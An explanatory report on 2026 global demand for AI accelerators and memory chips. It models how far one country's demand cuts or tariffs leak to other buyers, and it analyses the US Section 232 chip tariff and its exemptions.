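# What governments can do about global demand for AI chips and memory, and the limits of acting alone

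## Who buys AI chips and memory, and who makes them

Artificial intelligence needs processors, which calculate, and memory chips, which hold the data the processors work on. A few American companies buy much of the world's most advanced supply of both, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of it. In 2026 memory became scarce and expensive for everyone else, from carmakers to makers of cheap phones, and governments came under pressure to act. They can tax chips, license or refuse trade in them, set rules for data centres, intervene in the memory market or pay for new plants. The effect of any of these measures depends on the orders and contracts that link data centres to factories.

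### From order to factory

Demand starts with the hyperscalers, the few very large operators of data centres. Four of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet) are on course to spend roughly $650 billion on AI data centres in 2026, up from $217 billion in 2024, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Much of that money goes on servers built around AI accelerators, processors designed for training and running AI models. Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators. AMD competes with it, Google and Amazon design some of their own, and Huawei's Ascend is the main domestic line in China.

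Nvidia owns no chip factory. It books production well ahead at a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. For the most advanced accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC makes the chips in factories called fabs, building up circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers and then cutting each wafer into separate chips.

An accelerator is of little use without fast memory beside it. DRAM is the working memory of computers, phones, cars and servers. For accelerators, memory makers stack several DRAM chips to make high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all of it. Nvidia has to secure HBM from them separately from its wafers at TSMC. Advanced packaging then mounts the accelerator and its HBM stacks side by side on a common base, close enough for thousands of fine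 connections to run between them. A shortage of wafers, HBM or packaging is enough to delay the finished part.

Outside the accelerator, a server's general-purpose processor (the CPU) has its own, larger pool of ordinary DRAM, and its storage drives use NAND flash, which keeps data without power. Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, holds 72 accelerators with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, or about 21 terabytes in all. It also holds 36 CPUs with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM each, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026). The CPUs' DRAM totals 54 terabytes, more than double the HBM.

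### How AI takes memory from other buyers

HBM and ordinary DRAM start on the same kind of wafer, often in the same fabs, so using more wafers for one leaves fewer for the other. Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, then the newest generation, took about three times as many wafers as ordinary DDR5 memory to produce the same number of bits. HBM chips are larger because they need room for the vertical connections that run through the stack, and one bad chip or joint can ruin the whole stack.

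At that ratio, the 21 terabytes of HBM in the Vera Rubin rack use wafers that could have yielded about 62 terabytes of ordinary DRAM. With the 54 terabytes beside the CPUs, one rack takes as much wafer capacity as the memory for about 7,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. The true figure is probably higher because the rack uses HBM4, a newer generation than the one Micron was describing.

HBM prices fell over the year to the second quarter of 2026 while ordinary DRAM prices soared, according to Counterpoint figures reported in ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. By then, a gigabyte of HBM sold for nearly the same price as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. At equal prices, a wafer of HBM brings in about a third of the revenue of a wafer of ordinary DRAM, because it yields about a third as many gigabytes. A maker free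 to choose would therefore have little reason to make more HBM.

Le Monde Informatique reports that HBM revenue almost doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. HBM's share of DRAM revenue still fell, because revenue from standard DDR memory rose by 500 per cent and revenue from the low-power memory used in phones rose by almost 400 per cent. Counterpoint attributes the change to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many small steps and therefore use CPUs heavily. AI data centres used to install four accelerators for every CPU. They now install two, and the ratio may approach one to one.

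AI companies compete with phone and PC makers for ordinary DRAM and for the wafers it is made from, which are also used to make HBM. A policy that covered only accelerators would have little effect on the competition for ordinary DRAM.

HBM prices are likely to catch up. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecasts that HBM4 will sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The average for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.90. Even at $5.50, HBM would only bring in about as much revenue per wafer as DRAM at that average price, if the three-to-one ratio still held.

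### Why supply cannot catch up quickly

High prices should lead to more output, and memory makers are expanding. But a new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start producing, according to CSIS. Going from the decision to build to full output normally takes three to five years. The company first needs a site with enough power and water. Then it builds the clean room, a hall with air pure enough to keep dust from ruining the circuits, and fills it with machines that have long waiting lists. It then does test runs, which are slow because each wafer spends months passing through hundreds of steps, and engineers must wait that long to learn whether a correction has worked. Large customers also test samples before they order.

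*Who Makes DRAM?* (Sean, 2026), a guide for investors, identifies clean-room space as the bottleneck in production. Counterpoint forecasts that the major new fabs will begin producing only in 2028 (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). Until then, makers can move existing fabs to finer circuits, which puts more bits on each wafer, or switch wafers from one product to another. Switching does not increase the total number of wafers, and in 2026 it has favoured data centres. In the second quarter, makers gave most of their added capacity to server memory and their inventories were at historic lows, according to TrendForce (Evertiq, *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand*, 2026).

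### Four makers, one market

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 88 per cent of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and China's CXMT came fourth. The shares in the table are Counterpoint's, from Le Monde Informatique. The last column shows what each company told investors with its latest results, which Sean collected.

| Maker | Home | Share of DRAM revenue, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Position on supply |
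|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 33% | 38% | Short of capacity; steering output towards AI |
| SK hynix | South Korea | 33% | 29% | Expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 |
| Micron | United States | 26% | 21% | Cannot see when supply and demand will balance |
| CXMT | China | 5% | 9% | Makes ordinary DRAM rather than HBM |

A maker's nationality is a poor guide to where its fabs are, and both South Korea and the United States have plants to consider in any policy. CXMT is the only real newcomer. Its third-quarter revenue was more than seven times what it was a year earlier, and its gross margin was almost 90 per cent, according to 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, which draws on the company's accounts. But its share of the DRAM market fell by a percentage point from the second quarter, and Counterpoint thinks it may fall further as the Korean makers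 ship more HBM4. SK hynix held 57 per cent of HBM sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to Lapedus, *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*. Counterpoint expects Samsung to overtake it in 2027.

NAND has more makers. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, puts Samsung's share of revenue at 28 per cent, SK hynix's at 19 and that of Japan's Kioxia at 15. The Chinese maker YMTC ranked third by volume, with 16 per cent of all bits shipped, but earned only 13 per cent of revenue because it sells little to data centres and gets lower prices. SK hynix shipped about as many NAND bits as in the previous quarter but raised its average price by more than a fifth by selling more of them as storage drives for servers, which fetch higher prices.

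### Prices in 2026 and 2027

World DRAM revenue was nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 per cent more than a year earlier. Shipments rose about 4 per cent from the previous quarter, according to Sean. Because the two growth rates cover different periods, they cannot be combined to calculate how much prices rose over the year.

TrendForce put third-quarter DRAM revenue at $192.6 billion, up 24.5 per cent in three months (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026). Bits rose by 4 per cent over the same quarter, which implies an average price about a fifth higher than in the spring. For NAND, Choi puts full-year growth at around 400 per cent in revenue and 14 per cent in bits, so the average price more than quadrupled in twelve months.

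CSIS cited a forecast that sales of all kinds of memory would total $223 billion in 2025. DRAM sales alone now come close to that in a single quarter.

The rise was steepest at the start of 2026. Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025, the base for the yearly comparison, was $41.4 billion, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM (everything except HBM) would rise 45–50 per cent in the following quarter, as TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025* (2025) reported. Prices then nearly doubled in three months, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). The table uses TrendForce figures throughout, with revenue for the last quarter of 2025 calculated from the next quarter's growth rate.

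| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Contract price of conventional DRAM, change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4bn | Rising |
| Q4 2025 | about $54bn | +45–50% (forecast) |
| Q1 2026 | $97bn | +93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7bn | Sharply up |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6bn | Up, more slowly |
| Q4 2026 | – | +10–15% (forecast) |
| Q1 2027 | – | +5–10% (forecast) |
| Q2 2027 | – | +3–8% (forecast) |
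| Q3 2027 | – | 0–5% (forecast) |
| Q4 2027 | – | 0–5% (forecast) |

Compounding the 2027 forecasts gives prices 8 to 31 per cent higher at the end of the year than at its start. Counterpoint is a little more cautious and expects prices to settle around the middle of 2027. Neither firm expects prices to fall. The detail of the forecasts may not be reliable, because TrendForce presented a different pattern less than two weeks earlier. On 6 November it wrote that price increases should speed up in the first quarter of 2027, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Twelve days later, at a conference in Seoul, it presented the slowing path shown in the table.

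### What data centres take, and what they pay

CSIS expects data centres to consume roughly 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026, while other estimates start at about half. A rough check by value gives a figure near the lower end. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would take 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. Applied to the $650 billion that CSIS gives for the four American companies, that is about $305 billion, or some 45 per cent of a year's DRAM sales at the pace in the table. The share is smaller if NAND sales are included in the total, but purchases by smaller cloud companies, AI developers and Chinese operators would add to it. The largest buyers also tend to pay less per gigabyte than others do, so their share of the bits should be higher than their share of the money.

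OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data centres. CSIS equates this to about 40 per cent of world output. The figure is a maximum for future deliveries, so actual deliveries may be lower.

TrendForce expects memory's share of the cloud companies' capital spending to rise from 47 per cent in 2026 to 68 per cent in 2027, while the spending itself grows by a further 50 per cent. If the companies spend 100 in 2026, 47 goes on memory and 53 on everything else, such as accelerators, buildings, power equipment and networks. In 2027 they would spend 150, with 102 on memory and 48 on everything else. The whole increase would go to memory makers, and other spending would shrink slightly. A government that watched only the dollar totals would see a boom in AI investment, though a good part of the extra money would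 buy the same chips at higher prices.

### Protected and exposed buyers

Those prices do not affect every buyer equally, because buyers have different contracts. Buyers and makers used to renegotiate most memory prices every few months, and there was also a spot market for immediate delivery. The biggest customers now sign long-term agreements that reserve supply for several quarters or years and often cap the price. SK hynix has committed more than half of its 2027–2028 capacity this way, Sean notes, and Micron has committed most of its 2027 HBM. TrendForce estimates that price caps now cover nearly half of the DRAM that customers buy, Evertiq reported in December.

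When some buyers have price ceilings, the others face larger increases. If contract prices rise by 12 per cent on average in a quarter, and half of all purchases are already at their ceilings and cannot rise, prices for the other half must rise by 24 per cent. Real agreements are looser, but the effect is in the same direction. Buyers with ceilings can also push prices up by ordering more. After North American cloud companies signed their multi-year deals, they ordered additional server memory, which TrendForce names as the main reason for the third quarter's rise in contract prices.

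Most makers of PCs, phones and other devices are exposed to rising memory prices. Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese memory maker, raised its prices by more than 60 per cent in the third quarter as old contracts ran out, so buyers could suddenly lose protection from price rises. TechRadar, citing the magazine Fortune, reported that the contract price of one standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, reported that an older and plainer chip, common in laptops, reached $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row.

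These buyers have responded by buying less. TechRadar reports that shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20 per cent, and customers have turned to modules with less memory to stay within budget, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*. Samsung makes both memory and phones, and its memory business drove a record quarterly profit for the group while its phone division made a loss.

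Forecasts differ on whether deliveries to the exposed buyers will shrink further. Industry sources quoted in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) expect supply from the leading makers to drop by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts can be right only if suppliers cut deliveries to customers without long-term agreements and increase deliveries to customers with them.

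Large buyers that commit years ahead are better protected, and a device maker can be one of them. EconoTimes, citing a Korean newspaper, reported that Apple was close to a multi-year DRAM deal with Samsung in November. For most other device makers, supply is rationed only by price, so a tax or a further shortage affects them first, while a hyperscaler below its ceiling can keep ordering.

### Four meanings of "influencing demand"

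Politicians who promise to act on chip demand may mean any of four results, and a measure that achieves one can fail to achieve the others.

A government may want to lower world demand, meaning the number of chips that all buyers together would order at a given price. If the United States limited data-centre construction and its hyperscalers cancelled server orders, world demand would fall, at least until buyers elsewhere took up the freed supply. A government may also want to raise world demand. Tax relief on data-centre equipment does this if it leads a cloud company to order servers it would not otherwise have bought.

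Other measures move demand from one country to another. When the US government refuses a licence to export accelerators to a Chinese customer, Nvidia can offer the same production to a data centre in Texas. Chinese purchases fall, American purchases rise, and TSMC's fabs produce as much as before.

Governments can also move supply from one kind of buyer to another. In June 2026, American trade associations for telecoms companies, carmakers, medical device manufacturers and retailers asked the Trump administration to deal with the memory shortage. If the administration required memory makers to reserve part of their output for cars and medical devices, those industries would get their chips. But because the fabs are already full, other buyers, most likely data centres, would get fewer.

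## How much one country can change world demand

When buyers in one country purchase fewer chips, the makers can cut production or sell the unsold chips to other buyers at a lower price. The same problem arises in climate policy. When one country burns less oil, the price falls and other countries burn more. *Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest 2022) uses the term "leakage" for the part of the cut that this offsets. This reasoning also applies to memory and AI accelerators, but the problem is worse because chip makers have more reason than oil producers to keep producing when the price falls. An oil producer can leave oil in the ground and sell it next year, but a fab that stands idle for a month loses that month's output for good.

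### From a national cut to world output

In a hypothetical market where all buyers pay the same price, a policy covers buyers who take a share s of the chips, and other buyers take the remaining 1 − s. When the price falls by 1 per cent, the other buyers purchase e per cent more and the makers produce h per cent less, so e is the price elasticity of the other buyers' demand and h is the price elasticity of supply.

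Suppose the world makes 100 units of memory and a government makes the covered buyers purchase 6 fewer. The price then falls by x per cent. The other buyers purchase (1 − s) × e × x units more, and the makers produce h × x units less. The price settles when these changes add up to the 6 units that the covered buyers gave up:

6 = (1 − s)ex + hx

Leakage is the other buyers' part of that sum as a fraction of the whole. The price change x cancels out, which leaves:

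leakage = (1 − s)e / (h + (1 − s)e)

World output falls by the rest of the cut, a fraction equal to h / (h + (1 − s)e). If makers do not respond to price, h is zero and leakage is 100 per cent, so the fabs produce as much as before and the policy only changes who gets the chips. If the policy covers every buyer, s is 1 and leakage is zero.

### How output responds to price

The rise in prices during 2026 gives a rough idea of h. TechRadar compared the year's 369 per cent growth in DRAM revenue with a 4 per cent rise in shipments, which is a quarterly figure. If shipments grew at that pace all year, they rose 17 per cent, prices quadrupled and h was about 0.1. (For changes this large, h is the ratio of the logarithms.) Treating the 4 per cent as growth for the whole year would mean that prices rose to about 4.5 times their earlier level and h was about 0.03. Choi's figures for NAND, which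 all cover the same year, give 0.09.

Even 0.1 probably overstates how much output responds to price, because it attributes all the growth in output to the price. Makers produce more bits every year at any price. For 2018, each of the three large DRAM makers expected to ship about 20 per cent more bits, according to I-Connect007's *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?*. Growth of 17 per cent in a year when prices quadrupled would be no faster than that.

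The mix of products distorts the figure in the other direction. HBM yields fewer bits per wafer, so a maker that starts more wafers for it can ship few extra bits. An h of 0.03 is therefore a plausible assumption for the first few quarters after a policy change, but the data are also consistent with 0.1.

### How buyers respond to price

Published estimates of e for DRAM come from much older chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) collected estimates between 1.5 and 2.3 and used 1.8. *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (Siebert, 2010) found about 1 from data ending in 1996.

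These figures all describe demand for one generation of chip. When 64-kilobit chips became expensive, a computer maker could buy 256-kilobit chips instead, and Siebert found that buyers treated neighbouring generations as substitutes. A computer maker has no substitute for DRAM as a whole, so e for the whole market should be lower.

Phone and PC shipments in 2026 provide a check on e. They fell by about a fifth while DRAM prices rose at least fourfold. If each device carried as much memory as before, e was about 0.15. If each carried a fifth less, e was about 0.3. Both estimates assume that nothing else changed how many phones and PCs people wanted.

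The evidence on AI is weaker still. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which models the energy use of data centres, assumes an elasticity of demand for AI computing between 0.2 and 0.7, based on studies of other internet services. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how price affects the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, that developers use per request. Depending on the method, a 1 per cent price rise was associated with 0.12 per cent fewer tokens or 0.19 per cent more, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Yet between March and October 2026, while the price for a given quality fell, coding agents' use rose from 41,000 tokens per request to 118,000. Lower prices may well have caused part of that increase, but the agents also became more capable and took on longer tasks.

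The values of 0.5 for e and 0.6 for s are both assumptions. The value for e lies between the old DRAM estimates and the check on phones and PCs. The four largest American buyers together fall short of a 0.6 share, so the US government would have to reach nearly every American cloud company, including their data centres abroad.

### The same cut after three months and after five years

With these values, leakage over the first few quarters is 0.2 / 0.23, or about 87 per cent. The covered buyers give up 6 units, other buyers take 5.2 of them, and world output falls by 0.8. The formula gives a 26 per cent fall in price.

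Chipmakers have more ways to adjust as time passes. Within a quarter, a maker can only run its production lines or idle them, and idling them at 2026 prices loses a great deal of money. Within a year or two, it can delay buying machines for a clean room it has already built. Over three to five years, it can decide whether to build the next fab. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly distinguishes between one buyer, who can order more accelerators at about the same price each, and the world as a whole, which faces steeply rising costs because the chip supply chain adjusts slowly.

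Suppose h rises to 1 once makers can build or cancel fabs, so that a 10 per cent lower price leads to 10 per cent less capacity. Leakage then falls to 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17 per cent. The price falls by 5 per cent, other buyers take up 1 unit and world output falls by 5 units. This value of h is also an assumption, and makers' plans for 2028 and after will be the first real test of it. The table shows how leakage changes with each number.

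| Covered share of the market (s) | Other buyers' elasticity (e) | Leakage if h = 0.03 | Leakage if h = 0.1 | Leakage if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 87% | 67% | 17% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 73% | 44% | 7% |
| 60% | 1.8 | 96% | 88% | 42% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 94% | 83% | 32% |

In a shortage, then, a national cut mostly frees chips for other buyers, including carmakers at home and data centres in other countries. The buyers who respond most to price get most of the chips. Suppose the uncovered 40 per cent of the market is half device makers, with an elasticity of 0.2, and half foreign data centres, with an elasticity of 0.8. Foreign data centres would then take four-fifths of the released memory, even if the government had restrained its own data centres to help its carmakers.

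Over several years, the same policy can change how many fabs chip and memory makers build if they expect it to last. A company deciding in 2027 whether to build a fab that would open in 2030 has little reason to change its plans because of a two-year restriction. A policy also can't undo spending on fabs already under construction, which their owners will probably finish.

The same arithmetic applies to policies that raise demand. If tax relief leads the covered buyers to order 100 extra units during a shortage, about 87 are units that other buyers would otherwise have received. If the relief is permanent and h reaches 1, about 83 come from new capacity.

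Higher output also makes chips cheaper to produce, an effect the formula leaves out. Irwin and Klenow found that a DRAM maker's costs fell by about 20 per cent each time its cumulative output of a chip doubled. At that rate, 5 per cent less cumulative output leaves costs about 1.7 per cent higher. A lasting cut in one country's purchases would therefore make chips slightly more expensive to produce for everyone, and leakage would be a little smaller than the formula predicts.

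### Large cuts

The formula is accurate only for small changes in price. If the covered buyers halved their purchases, from 60 units to 30, the formula would give a price fall of 130 per cent, which is impossible. Recalculating with the same elasticities at every price gives a fall of about 64 per cent, with leakage of 90 per cent. The conclusion about who gets the chips still holds, but it is doubtful that elasticities would stay constant over so large a fall. At a third of today's price, phone makers might go back to fitting generous amounts of memory, and developers of AI models outside the policy might start projects that they cannot now afford.

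A price that low might also stop makers from running some lines. Prest shows that leakage disappears if governments cut supply and demand by the same amount, because the price then stays the same. South Korea and Taiwan could do this for the chips made on their territory, but the United States controls few of the plants. Cutting demand alone also weakens any agreement between buying countries, because the lower price increases what a country gains by leaving, as Asheim and Harstad show in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*. A country that stayed out of a chip agreement would gain cheaper accelerators.

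### Makers that hold back output

The formula assumes that makers take the market price as given. But four companies earn nearly all DRAM revenue, and each knows that its own output moves the price. Irwin and Klenow modelled this with an equation in which a maker's price equals the cost of making one more chip divided by (1 − the maker's market share / the elasticity of total demand). For a company with Samsung's 38 per cent share, the price is about 1.3 times that cost if the elasticity is 1.8, and more than four times if it is 0.5. The equation applies only while makers have spare capacity, so it does not describe 2026 well. But it shows that a few sellers facing buyers with little choice could charge very high prices without any physical shortage.

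Some observers think memory makers have deliberately limited supply. From May 2017 to January 2018, DRAM shipments were on average only 13 per cent higher than a year before, while the price per gigabit rose 47 per cent in the year to January, according to I-Connect007. *The Memory Market Isn't Correcting* (Aasholm, 2025) argues that makers now keep supply tight on purpose because they put profit margins ahead of volume. But the 2017–18 figures would look the same if makers had no clean-room space left to expand production, and makers are now spending heavily on new plants.

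If makers protect the price, they will respond to one country's cut in demand by producing less, rather than lowering the price to sell the chips as competing makers would. Leakage would then be below 87 per cent, and the policy would reduce world output sooner. This is the main reason the formula may overstate short-run leakage.

### Contracts, stockpiles and data centres that move

A cloud company that has reserved memory for 2027 under a long-term agreement may have to take it or pay for it, so a national limit may reduce its purchases only as its agreements run out. Long-term agreements also keep some buyers' prices from following the market. TrendForce reports that SK hynix's prices have risen more slowly than its rivals' because of its long-term contracts. If the market price fell but stayed above the price ceiling in a buyer's agreement, that buyer would pay the same price and have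 no reason to order more. If that were true of half the other buyers, leakage in the worked example would fall from 87 to 77 per cent, and the price drop given by the formula would grow from 26 to 46 per cent.

The opposite happens when buyers are waiting in line. A cloud company with a capped price may want more memory than its supplier will deliver. When another customer cancels, the supplier can ship those chips to the waiting company at the same price, so leakage is 100 per cent and the price does not fall. This case probably describes server memory better in 2026, because buyers are competing for allocation.

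Fear of shortage also makes buyers order more than they use. According to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, cloud companies cared more about securing supply than about price at the end of 2025, and other buyers had to do the same to keep their allocations. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that a year later, PC makers were still buying aggressively because they expected tight supply in 2027, while phone makers used up their stocks of storage chips and bought only enough to keep their suppliers' goodwill.

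If a large national cut convinced PC makers that the shortage was ending, they would draw on their stocks and buy less for a while. The price would fall further than the formula predicts, then partly recover. If a government announced a limit a year in advance, the price would rise first, because the covered buyers would order as much as they could before the limit took effect.

A hyperscaler can also avoid a rule on data centres in the United States by ordering the same servers for a site in another country. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, study the equivalent problem for carbon, where a climate policy lowers the world price of fuel and also drives factories abroad. They find that the two effects reinforce each other, and that when supply is highly elastic, the price effect is weaker but relocation is stronger.

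If hyperscalers in the worked example reorder half of the 6 units for data centres abroad, only 3 units reach the market as a real cut. In the short run, total leakage rises slightly, from 87 to 93 per cent. Over several years it rises from 17 to 58 per cent, and relocation causes most of the leakage. So a limit on data centres could reduce world output in the long run, but moving them abroad can defeat it. Whether the rule covers American companies everywhere or only buildings in the United States matters more with time.

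### When a large buyer can gain from a tariff

The price fall that undermines a policy to shrink the world's chip purchases also saves buyers money. In the short-run example, the covered buyers purchase 54 units instead of 60, but their spending falls by almost a third because each unit is also cheaper. A tariff can exploit the same effect.

Ossa and Redding (2026), in *The Economics of Tariffs*, explain how a country that makes up a large part of a market can gain from a small tariff. The tariff raises the price that buyers at home pay, so they import less, and the drop in orders pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive. The government collects the tariff on every imported unit, and foreign sellers in effect pay part of it. The country also loses the benefit of purchases that buyers would have made at the old price. This loss is smaller than the gain when the tariff is small, but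 it eventually catches up as the tariff rises.

If other countries don't retaliate, an importing country's best tariff is 1 divided by the elasticity of foreign supply to it. When the price of chips rises, that supply grows because makers produce more and other buyers buy fewer. In the notation of the leakage formula, the elasticity is (h + (1 − s)e) / s, so the best tariff is s / (h + (1 − s)e). That is about 260 per cent with the short-run numbers and 50 per cent with h at 1. For a country that buys 1 per cent of the world's chips, it is about 2 per cent even in a shortage. Ossa and Redding treat the best tariff for a truly small country as zero.

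A government that set its tariff at the short-run figure of 260 per cent, rather than at 50 per cent, would take much of the makers' profit for a year or two, but makers that expected this to continue would build fewer fabs. The formula assumes that the country imports all its chips and that sellers compete. If buyers are queueing elsewhere, a Korean maker facing an American tariff can send its memory to them and keep its price.

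American buyers would pay more under a tariff in any case, but their share of the burden depends on how much they cut their orders. If hyperscalers reduce purchases by only 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, makers would absorb about a third of a small tariff in the short run and about 9 per cent once capacity adjusts. American buyers would pay the rest, and the US Treasury would collect the revenue.

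Countries appear to have used this power before they joined the World Trade Organization, when they could set tariffs freely. *Optimal Tariffs and Market Power* (Broda, Limão and Weinstein, 2008) found that they set tariffs about 9 percentage points higher on goods whose foreign supply responds little to price. The size of the gain is less certain. *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026) estimates that American importers paid about 90 per cent of that year's US tariffs and foreign sellers the rest. Its method compares goods and countries with each other, so it cannot detect a fall in prices that affected all imports alike. Allowing for that possibility, the paper puts the net effect on the United States between a loss of 0.13 per cent of GDP and a gain of 0.10 per cent.

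Other countries can cancel the gain by retaliating. If they tax American exports, the prices that American sellers receive fall too. Each side then collects a little from the other, and both lose the trade that the tariffs prevent. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal calculate that US real income would fall by 0.34 per cent if every country responded in kind, even if the US tariffs did push down foreign prices. In *Making America Great Again?*, Ignatenko, Lashkaripour and colleagues (2025) likewise find that the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025 would bring modest gains at best if nobody retaliated, and a net loss if others did. *Tariffs and Retaliation* reports their calculation that the best uniform US tariff would be about 19 per cent, again only if foreign governments do not respond.

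South Korea or Taiwan could tax chip exports to the United States and would not need to look for other American goods to tax. American hyperscalers would bear most of that tax, because in 2026 they hardly cut their orders when prices rise.

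## Tariffs on imported chips

Since 15 January 2026 the United States has charged a 25 per cent duty on some imported AI accelerators, but few American buyers pay it. President Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), also outlines a second phase with broader chip tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American production. In early December 2026 the second phase was still only a plan, and most of the debate about chip tariffs is over what it should cover.

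### What the January tariff covers

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's guidance for importers, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, lists three customs classification headings for the new duty: 8471.50 (computer processing units), 8471.80 (other computer units) and 8473.30 (computer parts). Within these headings, importers owe the duty only on logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, and on products that contain them. The chip must also fall inside one of two performance bands, each of which combines total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules, with the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory.

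| TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Accelerator that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | AMD MI325X |

TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The older H100 has the same TPP but slower memory, so it falls outside the band. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin accelerators are too powerful for either band. The duty does not apply to DRAM and NAND because they are not logic chips.

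Even an H200 enters free of the duty if the importer intends it for one of seven uses in the United States.

| Exempt use | What the customs guidance includes |
|---|---|
| Data centres | Sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI |
| Repairs | Repairs and replacements |
| Research and development | Includes designing and improving prototypes |
| Startups | "Emerging growth companies", which in US securities law have annual revenue below about $1.2 billion |
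| Consumer electronics | Gaming, personal computers, workstations, cars |
| Civil industry | Factory robots and industrial machinery |
| Public sector | Any public-sector application |

The Commerce Secretary can exempt more uses. The American buyers not covered by the exemptions are mainly larger companies with smaller data centres. For example, a bank that put H200s in a 20-megawatt data centre would owe the duty unless the work counted as research, while a hyperscaler building a 500-megawatt site would not.

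The US tariff mainly targets chips that pass through the country on their way elsewhere. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a law firm's briefing, describes the covered products as those "not intended for use in the United States". In the same month as the order, the government opened the way for sales of such chips to China, and JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* treats the duty as the price newly authorised exporters pay. Bloomberg likewise described it as part of a deal with Nvidia, according to Clifford (2026), in *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232*. Importers normally get a refund of duty, called drawback, when they re-export goods. The proclamation rules that out, so an H200 that passes from Taiwan through the United States to China costs 25 per cent more.

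### Why most AI demand escapes it

The hyperscalers' large new sites qualify for the data-centre exemption, and most of the accelerators they order for those sites are too new to fall within the tariff's bands. The tariff does not cover the memory in their servers either. In the leakage formula, the American buyers who matter most are therefore not covered buyers, so the tariff does not cut their purchases and other countries have no reduction to offset.

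Ending the exemption alone would change little. A data centre that ordered Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks would still not pay the tariff, because the chips fall outside the bands. To tax most AI demand, the administration would also have to widen the list of products.

The United States also excluded accelerator cards and server racks when it revised its metals tariffs in April 2026, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, estimates in *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* that a 25 per cent chip tariff with many exemptions could raise costs by $4 billion, less than 1 per cent of what the four largest American cloud companies are spending on data centres this year.

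### Who pays when memory is sold out

The importer pays a tariff to customs but may recover some of the money by negotiating a lower price with the seller. If the second phase reached memory, American buyers would have little chance of doing this, because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have other customers waiting. Suppose a cloud company buys memory from Samsung for $100 and faces a 25% duty. Samsung would have to cut its price to $80 to keep the total at $100, and it has no reason to do so when a data centre in Ireland would pay $100 for the same memory. The cloud company therefore pays $125. Without those waiting customers, the makers would absorb about a third of the duty under the short-run assumptions used earlier.

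Long-term agreements that cap the supplier's price would give buyers little protection from the duty, unless the supplier has also agreed to pay it. A laptop maker without an agreement would be worse off, because it would pay the full market price and then the duty on that higher amount.

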